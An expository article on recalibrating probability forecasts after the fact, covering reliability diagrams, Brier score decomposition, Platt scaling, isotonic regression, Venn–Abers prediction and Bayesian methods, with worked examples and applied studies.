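# Recalibrating probability forecasts after the fact: isotonic and Bayesian methods, and what happens when the data drift

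## What does it mean to recalibrate a probability forecast?

Recalibrating a probability forecast means adjusting it after it has been issued, based on how the same forecaster's earlier forecasts turned out. The forecaster may be a weather service, a medical risk calculator, a betting market or a person. The adjustment requires only the probabilities the forecaster stated and a record of what happened. For example, if events given an 80% chance have happened only 60% of the time, the next 80% forecast is lowered to about 60%.

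In 2013 two American heart associations recommended statins for people whose estimated ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease exceeded 7.5%, and published a calculator for estimating it. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* (Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that the calculator substantially overestimates this risk, which would lead doctors who rely on it to treat too many people. Building a new calculator may not be feasible, but it is usually possible to rescale the output of the old one.

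### Calibration and the reliability diagram

A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities agree with the observed frequencies: events given 30% happen about 30% of the time, events given 70% about 70% of the time, and so on. Write Y = 1 if the event occurs and Y = 0 if it does not, and let p be the stated probability. Calibration then means

P(Y = 1 | p) = p, for every p that the forecaster uses.

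The definition does not require any single day to have a "true" probability of rain. Dawid (1982) stressed this advantage in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*. Because calibration compares a long run of forecasts with a long run of outcomes, one can check it without settling what a probability is. According to Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, this is the one standard notion of calibration for yes-or-no events. Forecasts of quantities such as temperature have several notions of calibration, and the most popular uses the probability integral transform (PIT), the probability that a forecast gave to values at or below the one that occurred.

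The usual way to check calibration is a reliability diagram, which plots the forecast probability on the horizontal axis and how often the events happened on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. Points below the diagonal mean that events happened less often than forecast, and points above it mean that they happened more often. A curve flatter than the diagonal shows overconfidence, with events forecast at 10% happening more than 10% of the time and events forecast at 90% happening less than 90% of the time. A curve steeper than the diagonal shows underconfidence, with forecasts too close to 50%.

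Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) drew such diagrams in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* for forecasts of rain one day ahead at Niamey, Niger, over 86 days in the summer of 2016. One set of forecasts came from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs its model 52 times; the share of runs with rain gives the probability. On days when 21 to 42 of the runs gave rain (40% to 81%), it rained 48% of the time. The curve is flat over this range, so rain was little more likely after a forecast of 80% than after one of 40%.

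When nearly every forecast is a different number, analysts can't count how often the event occurred among identical forecasts, so they sort forecasts into bins and plot one point per bin. The choice of bins can change the plot. For another of the Niamey forecasts, Dimitriadis and colleagues drew the diagram with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins and got three drastically different curves from the same data.

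### Scores

To compare forecasters one wants a number. The Brier score is the mean squared distance between forecast and outcome over n forecasts:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

The log score is

log score = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)].

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the log score. Both are proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true beliefs. For example, someone who believes the chance is 70% and forecasts q expects a Brier penalty of 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which is smallest at q = 0.7. The two scores differ most in how they penalise confident mistakes. If the event doesn't happen, moving the forecast from 90% to 99% raises the Brier penalty only from 0.81 to 0.98, but doubles the log penalty from 2.3 to 4.6. A forecast of 100% for an event that doesn't happen gets an infinite log penalty.

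The Brier score splits into parts, and the split, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973, explains what recalibration can do. Suppose the forecaster uses only certain values p₁, p₂, …, stating pₖ on nₖ occasions, and let oₖ be the frequency of the event on those occasions. The mean penalty within the group is

(pₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ),

a cost for the gap between statement and frequency plus a cost that would remain if the gap were closed. Averaging over the groups, with ȳ the overall frequency of the event (the base rate), gives

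Brier score = (1/n) Σ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − (1/n) Σ nₖ(oₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ).

The first sum is reliability, which is zero for a calibrated forecaster, so a low value is good despite the name. The subtracted sum is resolution, which is large when the forecaster sorts occasions into groups with very different event frequencies. The term ȳ(1 − ȳ) is uncertainty, which depends only on the events.

Dimitriadis and colleagues computed reliability and resolution for the Niamey forecasts with isotonic regression, which gives the same values as Murphy's formula whenever the observed frequency rises with the stated probability. The last column is the score minus the reliability term.

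| Rain forecast for Niamey | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Score without the reliability term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 | 0.200 |
| Climate records | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 | 0.212 |
| Ensemble after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 | 0.214 |
| Purely statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 | 0.189 |

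The raw ensemble scored worse than the 0.244 a forecaster would have got by stating the overall frequency of rain every day. But it had more resolution than the climate records, and removing its calibration errors would have moved it from last place to second. The figures in the last column are too optimistic, because the correction was fitted to the same 86 days used to judge it.

In machine learning the favourite summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency. With the forecasts sorted into bins, p̄ₖ the mean forecast in bin k and ȳₖ the event frequency there,

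ECE = Σ (nₖ/n) |p̄ₖ − ȳₖ|.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is easy to read because it is in percentage points, but it depends on how the forecasts are binned. Wide bins can hide errors that cancel out. If half the forecasts in a bin are 62% for events that happen 66% of the time, and the other half are 78% for events that happen 74% of the time, the average forecast and the average frequency are both 70%, and the bin adds nothing to the ECE. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) shows more generally that, with unlimited data, the binned error never exceeds the true error. In small samples, narrow bins can exaggerate the error. Two hundred forecasts spread evenly over 15 bins leave about 13 in each, and the observed frequency among 13 events that each have a 70% chance is routinely off by about 13 points, which ECE counts as miscalibration.

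*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) used simulation to examine how much this matters in practice. The simulated forecasts were calibrated by construction, yet the ECE was systematically large across a million repetitions with samples of 200 and 15 bins of equal width. The paper then used ECE to choose among three recalibration methods for each of ten image classifiers. Choosing by ECE gave the best method, as estimated from fitted curves, for three classifiers, compared with seven for the paper's own variant, which sets the number of bins from the data. Bins holding equal numbers of forecasts did better than bins of equal width.

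### Why calibration is not skill

Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town, and a forecaster says 30% every morning. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Dawid used the same case to argue that calibration is at most a minimal requirement for a good forecast.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) illustrates the loss with an example in which the event has a 90% chance in half the cases and a 10% chance in the other half. A forecaster who can tell the two kinds of case apart says 90% or 10% and has an expected Brier score of 0.09. A forecaster who always says 50% is just as well calibrated but scores 0.25. The difference of 0.16 measures the information missing from the constant forecast. Recalibration cannot recover it,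 because both kinds of case get the same forecast. Recalibration can therefore reduce only the reliability term, and improving resolution takes a better forecaster or more forecasters.

### The recalibration map

The function that turns a stated probability into a corrected one is the recalibration map. The ideal map is

m(p) = P(event | stated forecast p),

the frequency with which events happen when the forecaster says p. If rain follows 20% of the forecasts of 30%, then m(0.3) = 0.2. The within-group formula above shows why no other function of p does better on the Brier score: among the occasions when the forecaster says p, a replacement q costs (q − m(p))² plus a remainder that does not depend on q, so q = m(p) is cheapest. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove the same for every proper score. The curve in a reliability diagram is an estimate of this very function, and one can recalibrate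 by eye, finding the stated probability on the horizontal axis and reading off the height of the curve.

Most methods also require the map to be non-decreasing, so that raising the stated probability never lowers the corrected one. This preserves the forecaster's ranking of cases, except that some cases may become tied. Mishra and colleagues don't count a correction that reorders patients as recalibration, because they consider the result a different risk model.

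Dawid had a deeper doubt about forecasters who recalibrate themselves. Someone who forecasts daily and sees each outcome already has the whole record when stating today's 30%. Changing that number to 20% after looking at the record again means holding two probabilities for one event on the same information, which the Bayesian theory of rational belief forbids. Under that theory, a consistent forecaster must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, whatever the evidence. Dawid saw this as a problem for the theory, since no realistic forecaster is so sure. The objection does not apply to most recalibration, in which a user treats someone else's forecasts as data, like the readings of a thermometer that runs two degrees warm.

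In practice we don't know m, so we estimate it from a calibration set of past forecasts and their outcomes. Offline recalibration does this once and applies the resulting map unchanged to every later forecast. Online recalibration updates the map as each outcome arrives. The offline version is simpler and easier to audit, but it is vulnerable to drift, which is change over time in the data or in the forecaster's errors.

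The calibration set should not contain cases on which the forecaster was trained. A statistical model partly memorises its training cases, so its 95% forecasts may be right 95% of the time on those cases but only 80% of the time on new ones. A map fitted to the training cases would leave the 95% unchanged. To avoid this, forecasters can hold some data back or use cross-validation. Three-fold cross-validation splits the data in three, trains a model on two parts, forecasts the third, and rotates until every case has a forecast from a model that was not trained on it. The map is then fitted to the pooled forecasts. For the same reason, a fair test of the recalibrated forecasts needs further data not used to fit the map.

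### Platt scaling

The simplest map in common use has two parameters:

logit m(p) = a + b logit p, where logit p = log(p / (1 − p)).

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so the formula raises the stated odds to the power b and multiplies the result by eᵃ. If a = 0 and b = 0.5, the recalibrated odds are the square root of the stated odds. A forecast of 90% has odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

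| Stated | a = 0, b = 0.5 | a = 0, b = 2 | a = −0.69, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 1% | 5% |
| 30% | 40% | 16% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 70% | 60% | 84% | 54% |
| 90% | 75% | 99% | 82% |

The slope b corrects the spread of the forecasts. A value below 1 pulls overconfident forecasts toward 50%, and a value above 1 pushes underconfident ones away from it. The intercept a corrects forecasts that are consistently too high or too low. For example, a = −0.69 halves the odds of every forecast. With a = 0 and b = 1, the map changes nothing.

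An ordinary logistic regression of the outcomes on the logits of the forecasts fits the map by choosing the a and b that give the best log score on the calibration set. Because it estimates only two numbers, the method can work with few past forecasts. Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, give this as one reason it remains a strong baseline.

Medical researchers call the method logistic recalibration and credit the British statistician David Cox, who proposed it in a short 1958 article in *Biometrika*. In machine learning it is called Platt scaling, after Platt (1999), who worked with support vector machines, classifiers that output a raw score rather than a probability. Platt trained the classifier and then fitted an S-shaped curve that turned its scores into probabilities. Such scores can go straight into the curve, but probabilities need the logit first,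 because otherwise no choice of the curve's parameters a and b will leave already calibrated forecasts unchanged.

A large recent application is to prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event occurs, and a price of 70 cents is read as a probability of 70%. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) fits a and b separately by subject and time left to run, using 353 million trades on two exchanges. On Kalshi, one of the exchanges, political contracts about a week from their close had a slope of 1.83, so, ignoring the intercept, a price of 70 cents corresponded to a probability of about 83%. Weather contracts in their last hour had a slope of 0.69, so the same price corresponded to about 64%. These estimates are less certain than the number of trades suggests, because thousands of trades can depend on one election. Allowing for that, Le attributes about half of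 the variation in the slopes to noise. The finding that political prices are too close to 50% held on both exchanges.

Because errors run in opposite directions on a single exchange, one cannot safely guess the slope in advance. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) includes a small test of a guessed slope. Language models are said to hedge toward 50%, so an earlier convention stretches their forecasts with a fixed slope of √3, about 1.73. Applying that slope to the study's own forecasts, without fitting it to past outcomes, slightly worsened the Brier score, from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

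A two-parameter map can take only certain shapes. Suppose a forecaster's 20% and 50% forecasts are accurate, but events given 80% happen 60% of the time. Keeping the 50% forecast unchanged requires a = 0, and keeping the 20% forecast unchanged then requires b = 1, which leaves the 80% forecast uncorrected.

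## How does isotonic regression recalibrate forecasts of events?

Isotonic regression assumes only that the recalibration map never decreases. It can lower a forecaster's 80% forecasts to 60% and leave the 20% and 50% forecasts alone, which Platt scaling cannot do. But it has to estimate a whole curve from the calibration set, instead of the two numbers Platt scaling needs, and it does this badly when the set is small.

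Isotonic regression is much older than its use on forecasts. Ayer, Brunk and colleagues (1955), in *An Empirical Distribution Function for Sampling with Incomplete Information*, studied trials of an event at several settings, where the experimenter knows only that the chance of success falls from each setting to the next. Their examples were bio-assay, which measures a substance's strength by its effect on living things, and proximity fuzes, which set off a shell as it nears its target. Zadrozny and Elkan (2002), in *Transforming classifier scores into accurate multiclass probability estimates*, used the scores of machine-learning classifiers as the settings.

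### The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm

Sort the calibration set by forecast, so that p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ pₙ, and let yᵢ be 1 if event i happened and 0 if it did not. Isotonic regression finds the fitted values θ₁, …, θₙ that

minimise Σ (yᵢ − θᵢ)², subject to θ₁ ≤ θ₂ ≤ … ≤ θₙ.

Isotonic regression minimizes the sum of squared errors, which is n times the Brier score of the corrected forecasts, so no other non-decreasing map has a lower Brier score on the calibration set. The fit uses only the order of the forecasts, so squaring every forecast would leave the fitted values unchanged. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado describe the n outcomes as a point in n-dimensional space and the fitted values as the closest point to it among all non-decreasing sequences.

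The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds this solution exactly:

1. Put each case in a block of its own, with its outcome (0 or 1) as the block's value. Cases with identical forecasts share a block from the start, and its value is their average outcome.
2. Look for two neighbouring blocks in which the one with the lower forecasts has the higher value. Such a pair violates the constraint.
3. Merge the two blocks and give the new block the average of all the outcomes in it.
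4. Repeat until no violating pair remains.

Each merge removes one block, so the procedure must end. Suppose a forecaster gave eight events probabilities rising from 0.1 to 0.8, and the third, fifth, sixth and eighth of them happened.

| Forecast | Outcome | After one merge | After two merges | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
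| 0.4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The event at 0.3 happened and the one at 0.4 did not, so the algorithm replaces both outcomes with 1/2. It does the same at 0.6 and 0.7. That merge creates a new violation, because the value at 0.5 is 1 and the block above it now has the value 1/2. The algorithm then averages the three outcomes 1, 1 and 0 to get 2/3.

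The Brier score on these eight cases falls from 0.205 to 0.146, and the log score from 0.584 to 0.412. Ayer and colleagues showed that pooling yields the maximum-likelihood estimates. For yes-or-no events, maximizing the likelihood is the same as minimizing the log score, so pooling gives the best possible log score too.

We can also find the fitted values from a graph, without any merging, and Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015) use this approach in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* to speed up the computation. If we plot the running count of events against the running count of cases and stretch a string tightly beneath the points from the first to the last, the slope of the string at each case is the fitted value. In the example, the string touches the points after two, four, seven and eight cases, where the running counts are 0, 1, 3 and 4, so its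 slopes are 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1.

Recalibration can also improve decisions. Suppose someone acts whenever the probability exceeds a threshold t, with a loss of t for each false alarm and 1 − t for each missed event. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that, on the calibration set, isotonic regression never increases the total loss, whatever the threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the raw forecasts in the example lead to three mistakes (missing the events at 0.3 and 0.5 and acting at 0.7 when no event occurred), and the recalibrated ones lead to two.

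### Why every block is calibrated on the data that produced it

Each merge sets a block's value to the average of its outcomes, so when the algorithm stops, every fitted value equals the fraction of events that happened among the cases with that value. In the example, three cases have the fitted value 2/3, and two of those three events happened. The recalibrated forecasts therefore have an expected calibration error (ECE) of exactly zero on the calibration set.

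This property is easy to achieve. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions*, prove that a procedure has it exactly when it sorts the cases into groups and outputs each group's average outcome, so even giving every case the overall frequency qualifies. Isotonic regression also chooses the groups, drawing the boundaries where they most improve the Brier score, and the user doesn't have to set the number of groups.

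New forecasts are another matter. A forecaster who says 0.8 again will see the forecast changed to 100%, on the evidence of one event.

### Certainty, steps and ties

Isotonic regression often outputs probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, as in the example. If the event with the lowest forecast in the calibration set did not happen, the map sends that forecast to 0%, because its block has the value 0 and no block above it can have a lower value. Likewise, the highest forecast goes to 100% if its event happened. Suppose a forecaster with no skill puts different probabilities on a series of fair coin tosses. The lowest forecast has an even chance of becoming 0% and the highest an even chance of becoming 100%, so there is a three-in-four chance that the map treats at least one toss as certain. A larger calibration set does not lower this chance, but it does narrow the range of forecasts that become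 0% or 100%.

One wrong forecast of 0% or 100% makes the average log score infinite. Vovk and colleagues argue that under realistic conditions this is bound to happen once there are enough new forecasts. In *Venn-Abers Predictors*, Vovk and Petej (2012) applied isotonic regression to six kinds of classifier on nine small data sets, and the log score was infinite in all 54 combinations. They fitted the isotonic maps to the classifiers' own training cases, which invites overfitting. But Vovk and colleagues later used a separate calibration set of 1,000 cases and again got an infinite log score for all six classifiers.

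A quick fix is to clip the outputs. *Predicting 5-Year Mortality After Prosthetic Joint Infection* sorts patients into ten groups by forecast and limits the recalibrated forecasts to the range between the groups' lowest and highest death rates. Another idea, which a reviewer suggested to Vovk and colleagues, is to add two imaginary cases to the calibration set, one where the event happened despite the lowest possible forecast and one where it didn't happen despite the highest. These cases would have little effect away from the ends in a large calibration set, but the example has only eight real cases, so they change the fitted values a lot, to 1/3, 1/3, 1/2, 1/2 and then 3/5 for all the rest.

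The map also rises in steps. The least-squares problem fixes its value only at the forecasts in the calibration set, so software has to fill the gaps by some convention. If a new forecast takes the corrected value of the nearest calibration forecast, as in Vovk and Petej's experiments, 0.74 becomes 67% and 0.76 becomes 100%. Forecasts on the same step become identical, so 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 all become 67%. If events forecast at 0.7 really are more likely than events forecast at 0.5, the corrected forecasts have lost some resolution.

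Isotonic regression overfits most where data are sparse. *Probability calibration-based prediction of recurrence rate* recalibrated models that forecast relapse in patients with lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. For three of the models, isotonic regression lowered the ECE but raised the largest error in any bin. The increase was among the high forecasts, and the study attributes it to having too few relapses to fit the curve accurately there.

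A final weakness is that isotonic regression assumes events never become less frequent as the forecast probability rises. If events given 60% happen 70% of the time and events given 70% happen 60% of the time, it gives both groups the same probability, somewhere between 60% and 70%, however much data it has. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, mentions a variant that averages several "near-isotonic" maps, which are allowed to decrease slightly.

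### How fast the error shrinks

With more data, the blocks become narrower and their frequencies more accurate, but for a given amount of data, narrower blocks have less accurate frequencies. A block of width h on the forecast scale holds roughly nh of the n cases, so its frequency is off by about 1/√(nh) due to chance. Giving the whole block one value adds an error of about h, because the true frequency changes across it. The sum of the two errors is smallest when h is about n^(−1/3). The error of the map is then also about n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many cases.

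Platt scaling learns faster than isotonic regression when its formula has the right shape. Its error then falls as n^(−1/2), so four times as many cases halve it. If the shape is wrong, some error remains however many cases are added. Vovk and colleagues give the example of support vector machines, whose scores cluster around −1 and +1 as the training data grow. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a two-parameter curve can do little better than forecast 25% for one cluster and 75% for the other. Those forecasts have a log score of 0.811 (base 2, lower is better), against 0.721 for the true probabilities. They see no such limit for isotonic regression, which can turn tiny differences in score into large differences in probability.

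The n^(−1/3) rate relies on the true map being well behaved. For example, a 2023 proof by Lars van der Laan and others requires the map's rises and falls to add up to a finite total. In *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*, Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026) proved that isotonic regression reaches calibration without any such condition, which had been an open question. They assume only that the outcomes are yes or no and that the old and new cases are independent draws from the same distribution.

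Their proof starts by counting. How many different values can the fitted map take? For outcomes such as temperatures there may be as many values as cases. For yes-or-no outcomes, each fitted value is a fraction a/b, where b is the number of cases in the block and a the number of events. Different blocks need different fractions, and only a few fractions have small denominators:

0/1, 1/1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, …

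A fraction with denominator b needs at least b cases, so taking the fractions in order of increasing denominator gives the most distinct values. The first seven need 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 18 cases, so 18 outcomes can produce at most seven distinct values. The eight outcomes in the worked example produce four, the most that eight can.

For large n, number theory supplies the totals. There are about 3K²/π² such fractions with denominators up to K, and together they use about 2K³/π² cases. Setting the number of cases equal to n and solving for K gives a maximum of about

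3/(4π²)^(1/3) · n^(2/3) ≈ 0.88 n^(2/3)

distinct values. The best earlier bound was 3n^(2/3). For 1,000 cases, the new limit, including its small correction term, is 89 values. It is also exact, because Rossellini and colleagues construct sequences of outcomes that reach it.

When the map has few distinct values, its blocks tend to be large and their frequencies reliable. Suppose the map has k blocks and block j receives a share Pⱼ of future forecasts. The block's frequency comes from about nPⱼ cases and is off by about 1/√(nPⱼ), which adds Pⱼ/√(nPⱼ) = √(Pⱼ/n) to the ECE on new forecasts. The sum over the blocks is largest when all the shares are equal, where it is √(k/n). With k = 0.88 n^(2/3), this is proportional to n^(−1/6). The full theorem has an extra factor of √(log n) because the algorithm picks its blocks after seeing the outcomes, so the bound must hold for every block it might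 have picked.

This rate is slow. Halving n^(−1/6) takes 64 times as many cases, and with the constants in the proof, the 95% bound on the ECE stays above 100 percentage points until there are more than a billion cases. The theorem therefore shows that the error goes to zero, but it doesn't give a useful figure for an ordinary calibration set. Rossellini and colleagues think the error actually shrinks much faster. In their simulations the number of blocks, k, grew only about as fast as n^(1/3), and substituting that into √(k/n) gives the n^(−1/3) rate again.

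No theorem of this kind can hold for Platt scaling. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, proved that a method whose maps always send different forecasts to different outputs cannot be calibrated for every distribution, even with unlimited data. In an extreme case, the event is either certain or impossible at each exact forecast, such as 0.41372, and the pattern is so erratic that the outcome at one forecast does not help predict the outcomes at nearby ones. Since exact forecasts almost never repeat, the calibration set looks like a series of coin tosses, and Platt scaling moves every forecast close to 50%. But different forecasts still get slightly different outputs, so the events given any one output happen either always or never, and every output is wrong by about 50 percentage points. A block that sends a whole range of forecasts to 50% is calibrated,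 because half the events in the range happen.

Real forecasters don't behave like this, so the result is no evidence that Platt scaling does badly in practice. It does mean that users of Platt scaling have to assume the forecaster's errors are somewhat smooth, an assumption isotonic regression doesn't require.

### Smoothing the steps

The grouping that makes the theorem possible also reduces resolution, and several methods try to recover it by drawing a smoother curve through the isotonic fit. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) uses perhaps the simplest method, which places each block's value at the median forecast in the block and joins the points with straight lines. In the worked example, the medians are 0.15, 0.35, 0.6 and 0.8, with heights 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1. A forecast of 0.5 becomes 60% and one of 0.7 becomes 83%, where the step map gave 67% for both. The forecast of 0.8 still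 becomes 100%, so interpolation removes the steps and most of the ties but not the false certainty.

Resin tested this on seven image classifiers that assign a probability to each of 100 categories, and recalibrated each category separately. The table shows averages over the seven classifiers, multiplied by 100. Histogram binning, included for comparison, sorts forecasts into a preset number of bins and replaces each forecast with the event frequency in its bin.

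| Method | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.327 | 0.039 | 0.702 |
| Histogram binning | 0.865 | 0.003 | 0.128 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.333 | 0.021 | 0.677 |
| Interpolated isotonic regression | 0.323 | 0.035 | 0.702 |

Isotonic regression nearly halved the reliability term, but it lost more in resolution, so the Brier score got slightly worse. Interpolation improved reliability less but kept all the resolution, and its score was the best of the four. When Resin also rescaled each image's 100 probabilities to add up to one, the scores of both isotonic versions improved, to 0.324 for the steps and 0.320 for the interpolated map. The gains are small. Histogram binning has by far the lowest calibration error in the table and by far the worst score, which shows why a recalibration method shouldn't be judged by its calibration error alone.

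Other versions replace the step function with a smooth curve. *Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) describes a 2011 proposal by Jiang and others that runs a rising curve through representative points of the isotonic fit. *Spline-Based Probability Calibration* (2018) fits a cubic spline, a chain of smoothly joined cubic curves.

### Venn–Abers prediction

Venn–Abers prediction deals with the false certainty, and it comes with a guarantee for samples of any size. Vovk and Petej introduced it and took "Abers" from the initials of the five people who wrote the 1955 paper. To recalibrate a new forecast, run isotonic regression twice:

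1. Add the new forecast to the calibration set as if its event had not happened, fit the map, and read off the value p₀ at the new forecast.
2. Add it as if the event had happened, fit again, and read off p₁.

The result is a pair of probabilities, with p₀ below p₁. For the eight cases of the worked example the pairs are as follows.

| New forecast | Isotonic regression | p₀ | p₁ | Merged forecast |
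|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 67% | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 60% | 100% | 71% |

The intervals are wide because one extra case can change the fit a lot when there are only eight others. The two fits get closer with more data, and *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the distance between them to measure the corrected forecast's uncertainty.

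The merged forecast in the last column comes from the formula

p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁).

If the event happens, p₁ would have been the better forecast, and stating p instead adds log(p₁/p) to the log penalty. If it does not happen, p₀ would have been better, and stating p adds log((1 − p₀)/(1 − p)). The formula makes the two extra penalties equal, which keeps the larger of them as small as possible. With N₀ non-events and N₁ events in the calibration set, the merged forecast always lies between 1/(N₀ + 2) and 1 − 1/(N₁ + 2), so it is never exactly 0 or 1. The range is 17% to 83% for the worked example, and 0.2% to 99.8% for a calibration set with 500 of each.

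Vovk and Petej prove that one of the two probabilities is perfectly calibrated, namely p₁ if the event happens and p₀ if it does not. They pool the new case, with its true outcome, with the calibration cases and ignore their order. If all the cases are independent draws from one distribution, the new case is equally likely to be any member of the pool. The isotonic fit splits the pool into blocks, and in a block with the value 2/3, two thirds of the outcomes are events. So if the new case falls in that block, its event has a chance of exactly 2/3. The value of the new case's block is p₁ if the event happened and p₀ if it did not, because p₁ comes from the fit that counts the new case as an event and p₀ from the fit that counts it as a non-event.

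The calibrated member of the pair is the one a person would pick with hindsight, so nobody knows which one it is at the time of the forecast. The interval also need not contain the event's true probability, although *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes it as guaranteed to do so. For example, suppose the forecaster who always says 50% about events whose chance is either 90% or 10% has seen 500 of 999 events happen. Then p₀ = 500/1000 and p₁ = 501/1000, so the interval runs from 50.0% to 50.1%, and the true probability of every event lies far outside it. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) correctly states that the interval contains a calibrated prediction.

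The original method also retrained the forecaster twice for every new case, which is impractical for large models. The later version by Vovk and colleagues does not retrain the forecaster. It computes p₀ and p₁ in advance for every position a new forecast could take among the old ones, so each new case needs only a quick search. Another variant splits the data into several parts, as in cross-validation, and merges the resulting pairs, but the merged result loses the formal guarantee that a single pair has.

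In the experiment with 1,000 calibration cases, isotonic regression had an infinite log score for all six classifiers. The merged Venn–Abers forecasts scored between 0.47 and 0.51, on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 1. The improvement was much smaller on the Brier score, which cannot become infinite. For a simple decision tree, the Brier score fell from 0.4378 to 0.4370 on the same kind of scale.

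## How do Bayesian methods recalibrate forecasts?

Isotonic regression can turn a forecast of 80% into a certainty based on one event. Bayesian methods need more evidence to make so large a correction. The user starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible recalibration maps chosen before seeing any outcomes. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior by shifting probability towards the maps that made the observed outcomes likely. The corrected forecast is the average of the maps' forecasts, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

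### A prior centred on no correction

Suppose a forecaster's 80% forecasts came true 5 times out of 10. The raw frequency is 50%, but with only ten cases, the forecaster may have been unlucky. The usual prior for an unknown frequency is a Beta distribution, whose two parameters act as counts of imaginary events and non-events. A Beta(8, 2) prior treats the forecaster as having already made ten 80% forecasts, eight of which came true. Adding the five real events and five real non-events gives Beta(13, 7), with a mean of 13/20, so the corrected forecast is 65%.

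The table shows how the correction depends on the weight of the prior and the length of the record. All three priors have a mean of 80%.

| Record of the 80% forecasts | Raw frequency | Beta(0.8, 0.2) | Beta(8, 2) | Beta(80, 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 1 | 0% | 40% | 73% | 79% |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 53% | 65% | 77% |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 50% | 53% | 65% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 53% |

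Statisticians call this pull towards the prior shrinkage. It fades as the record grows, so the choice of prior matters most when data are scarce. The posterior also shows how uncertain the correction is. Beta(13, 7) puts 95% of its probability between 43% and 84%, so after ten cases the forecaster's 80% could still be right.

Correcting each stated probability separately wastes information, since a forecaster who is overconfident at 80% is probably overconfident at 85% too. Bayesian logistic recalibration uses the two-parameter map from Platt scaling, logit m(p) = a + b logit p, and puts the prior on a and b. No correction means a = 0 and b = 1, so those are the natural centres. With normal priors whose standard deviations are s and t, the logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant,

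Σ [yᵢ log m(pᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − m(pᵢ))] − a²/(2s²) − (b − 1)²/(2t²).

Platt scaling maximises the sum alone, and the last two terms penalise moving away from the stated forecasts. For example, if the data alone suggest a slope of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.3, and the prior for the slope has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the data and the prior get about equal weight and the posterior slope is about 0.75. With a hundred times as much data, the standard error is 0.03 and the posterior slope is about 0.505.

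In *Comparison of Bayesian approaches for developing prediction models in rare disease*, Cardoso, McDonald and colleagues (2024) applied the method to MODY, a rare inherited form of diabetes that doctors often mistake for type 1. The original risk model was built from a sample of 177 patients with MODY and 278 with type 1. MODY was far rarer in a study of the general population, with 7 cases among 1,171 patients, so the model's forecasts were much too high. Recalibrating on this second group gave an intercept of −4.39 (95% interval −5.41 to −3.56) and a slope of 0.96 (0.49 to 1.54). A forecast of 50% becomes 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.4% to 2.8%.

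The priors shrank the estimates little here. They were centred correctly, but a standard deviation of 10 on a slope allows almost any value. The Bayesian analysis did provide a realistic range. Cardoso and colleagues fitted the original model and the correction together, so the range also includes the uncertainty in the original model. Refitting the whole risk model to the seven cases worked less well because its coefficients became very uncertain. For example, the interval for the effect of a patient's sex ran from 1.33 to 10.22, compared with 0.67 to 2.06 in the original sample.

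Averaging over the posterior also makes forecasts less extreme. If the corrected logit is equally likely to be 1 or 5, the corresponding probabilities are 73% and 99%, which average to 86%. Using the middle value, a logit of 3, would give 95%. Greater uncertainty about the map usually moves the averaged forecast closer to 50%.

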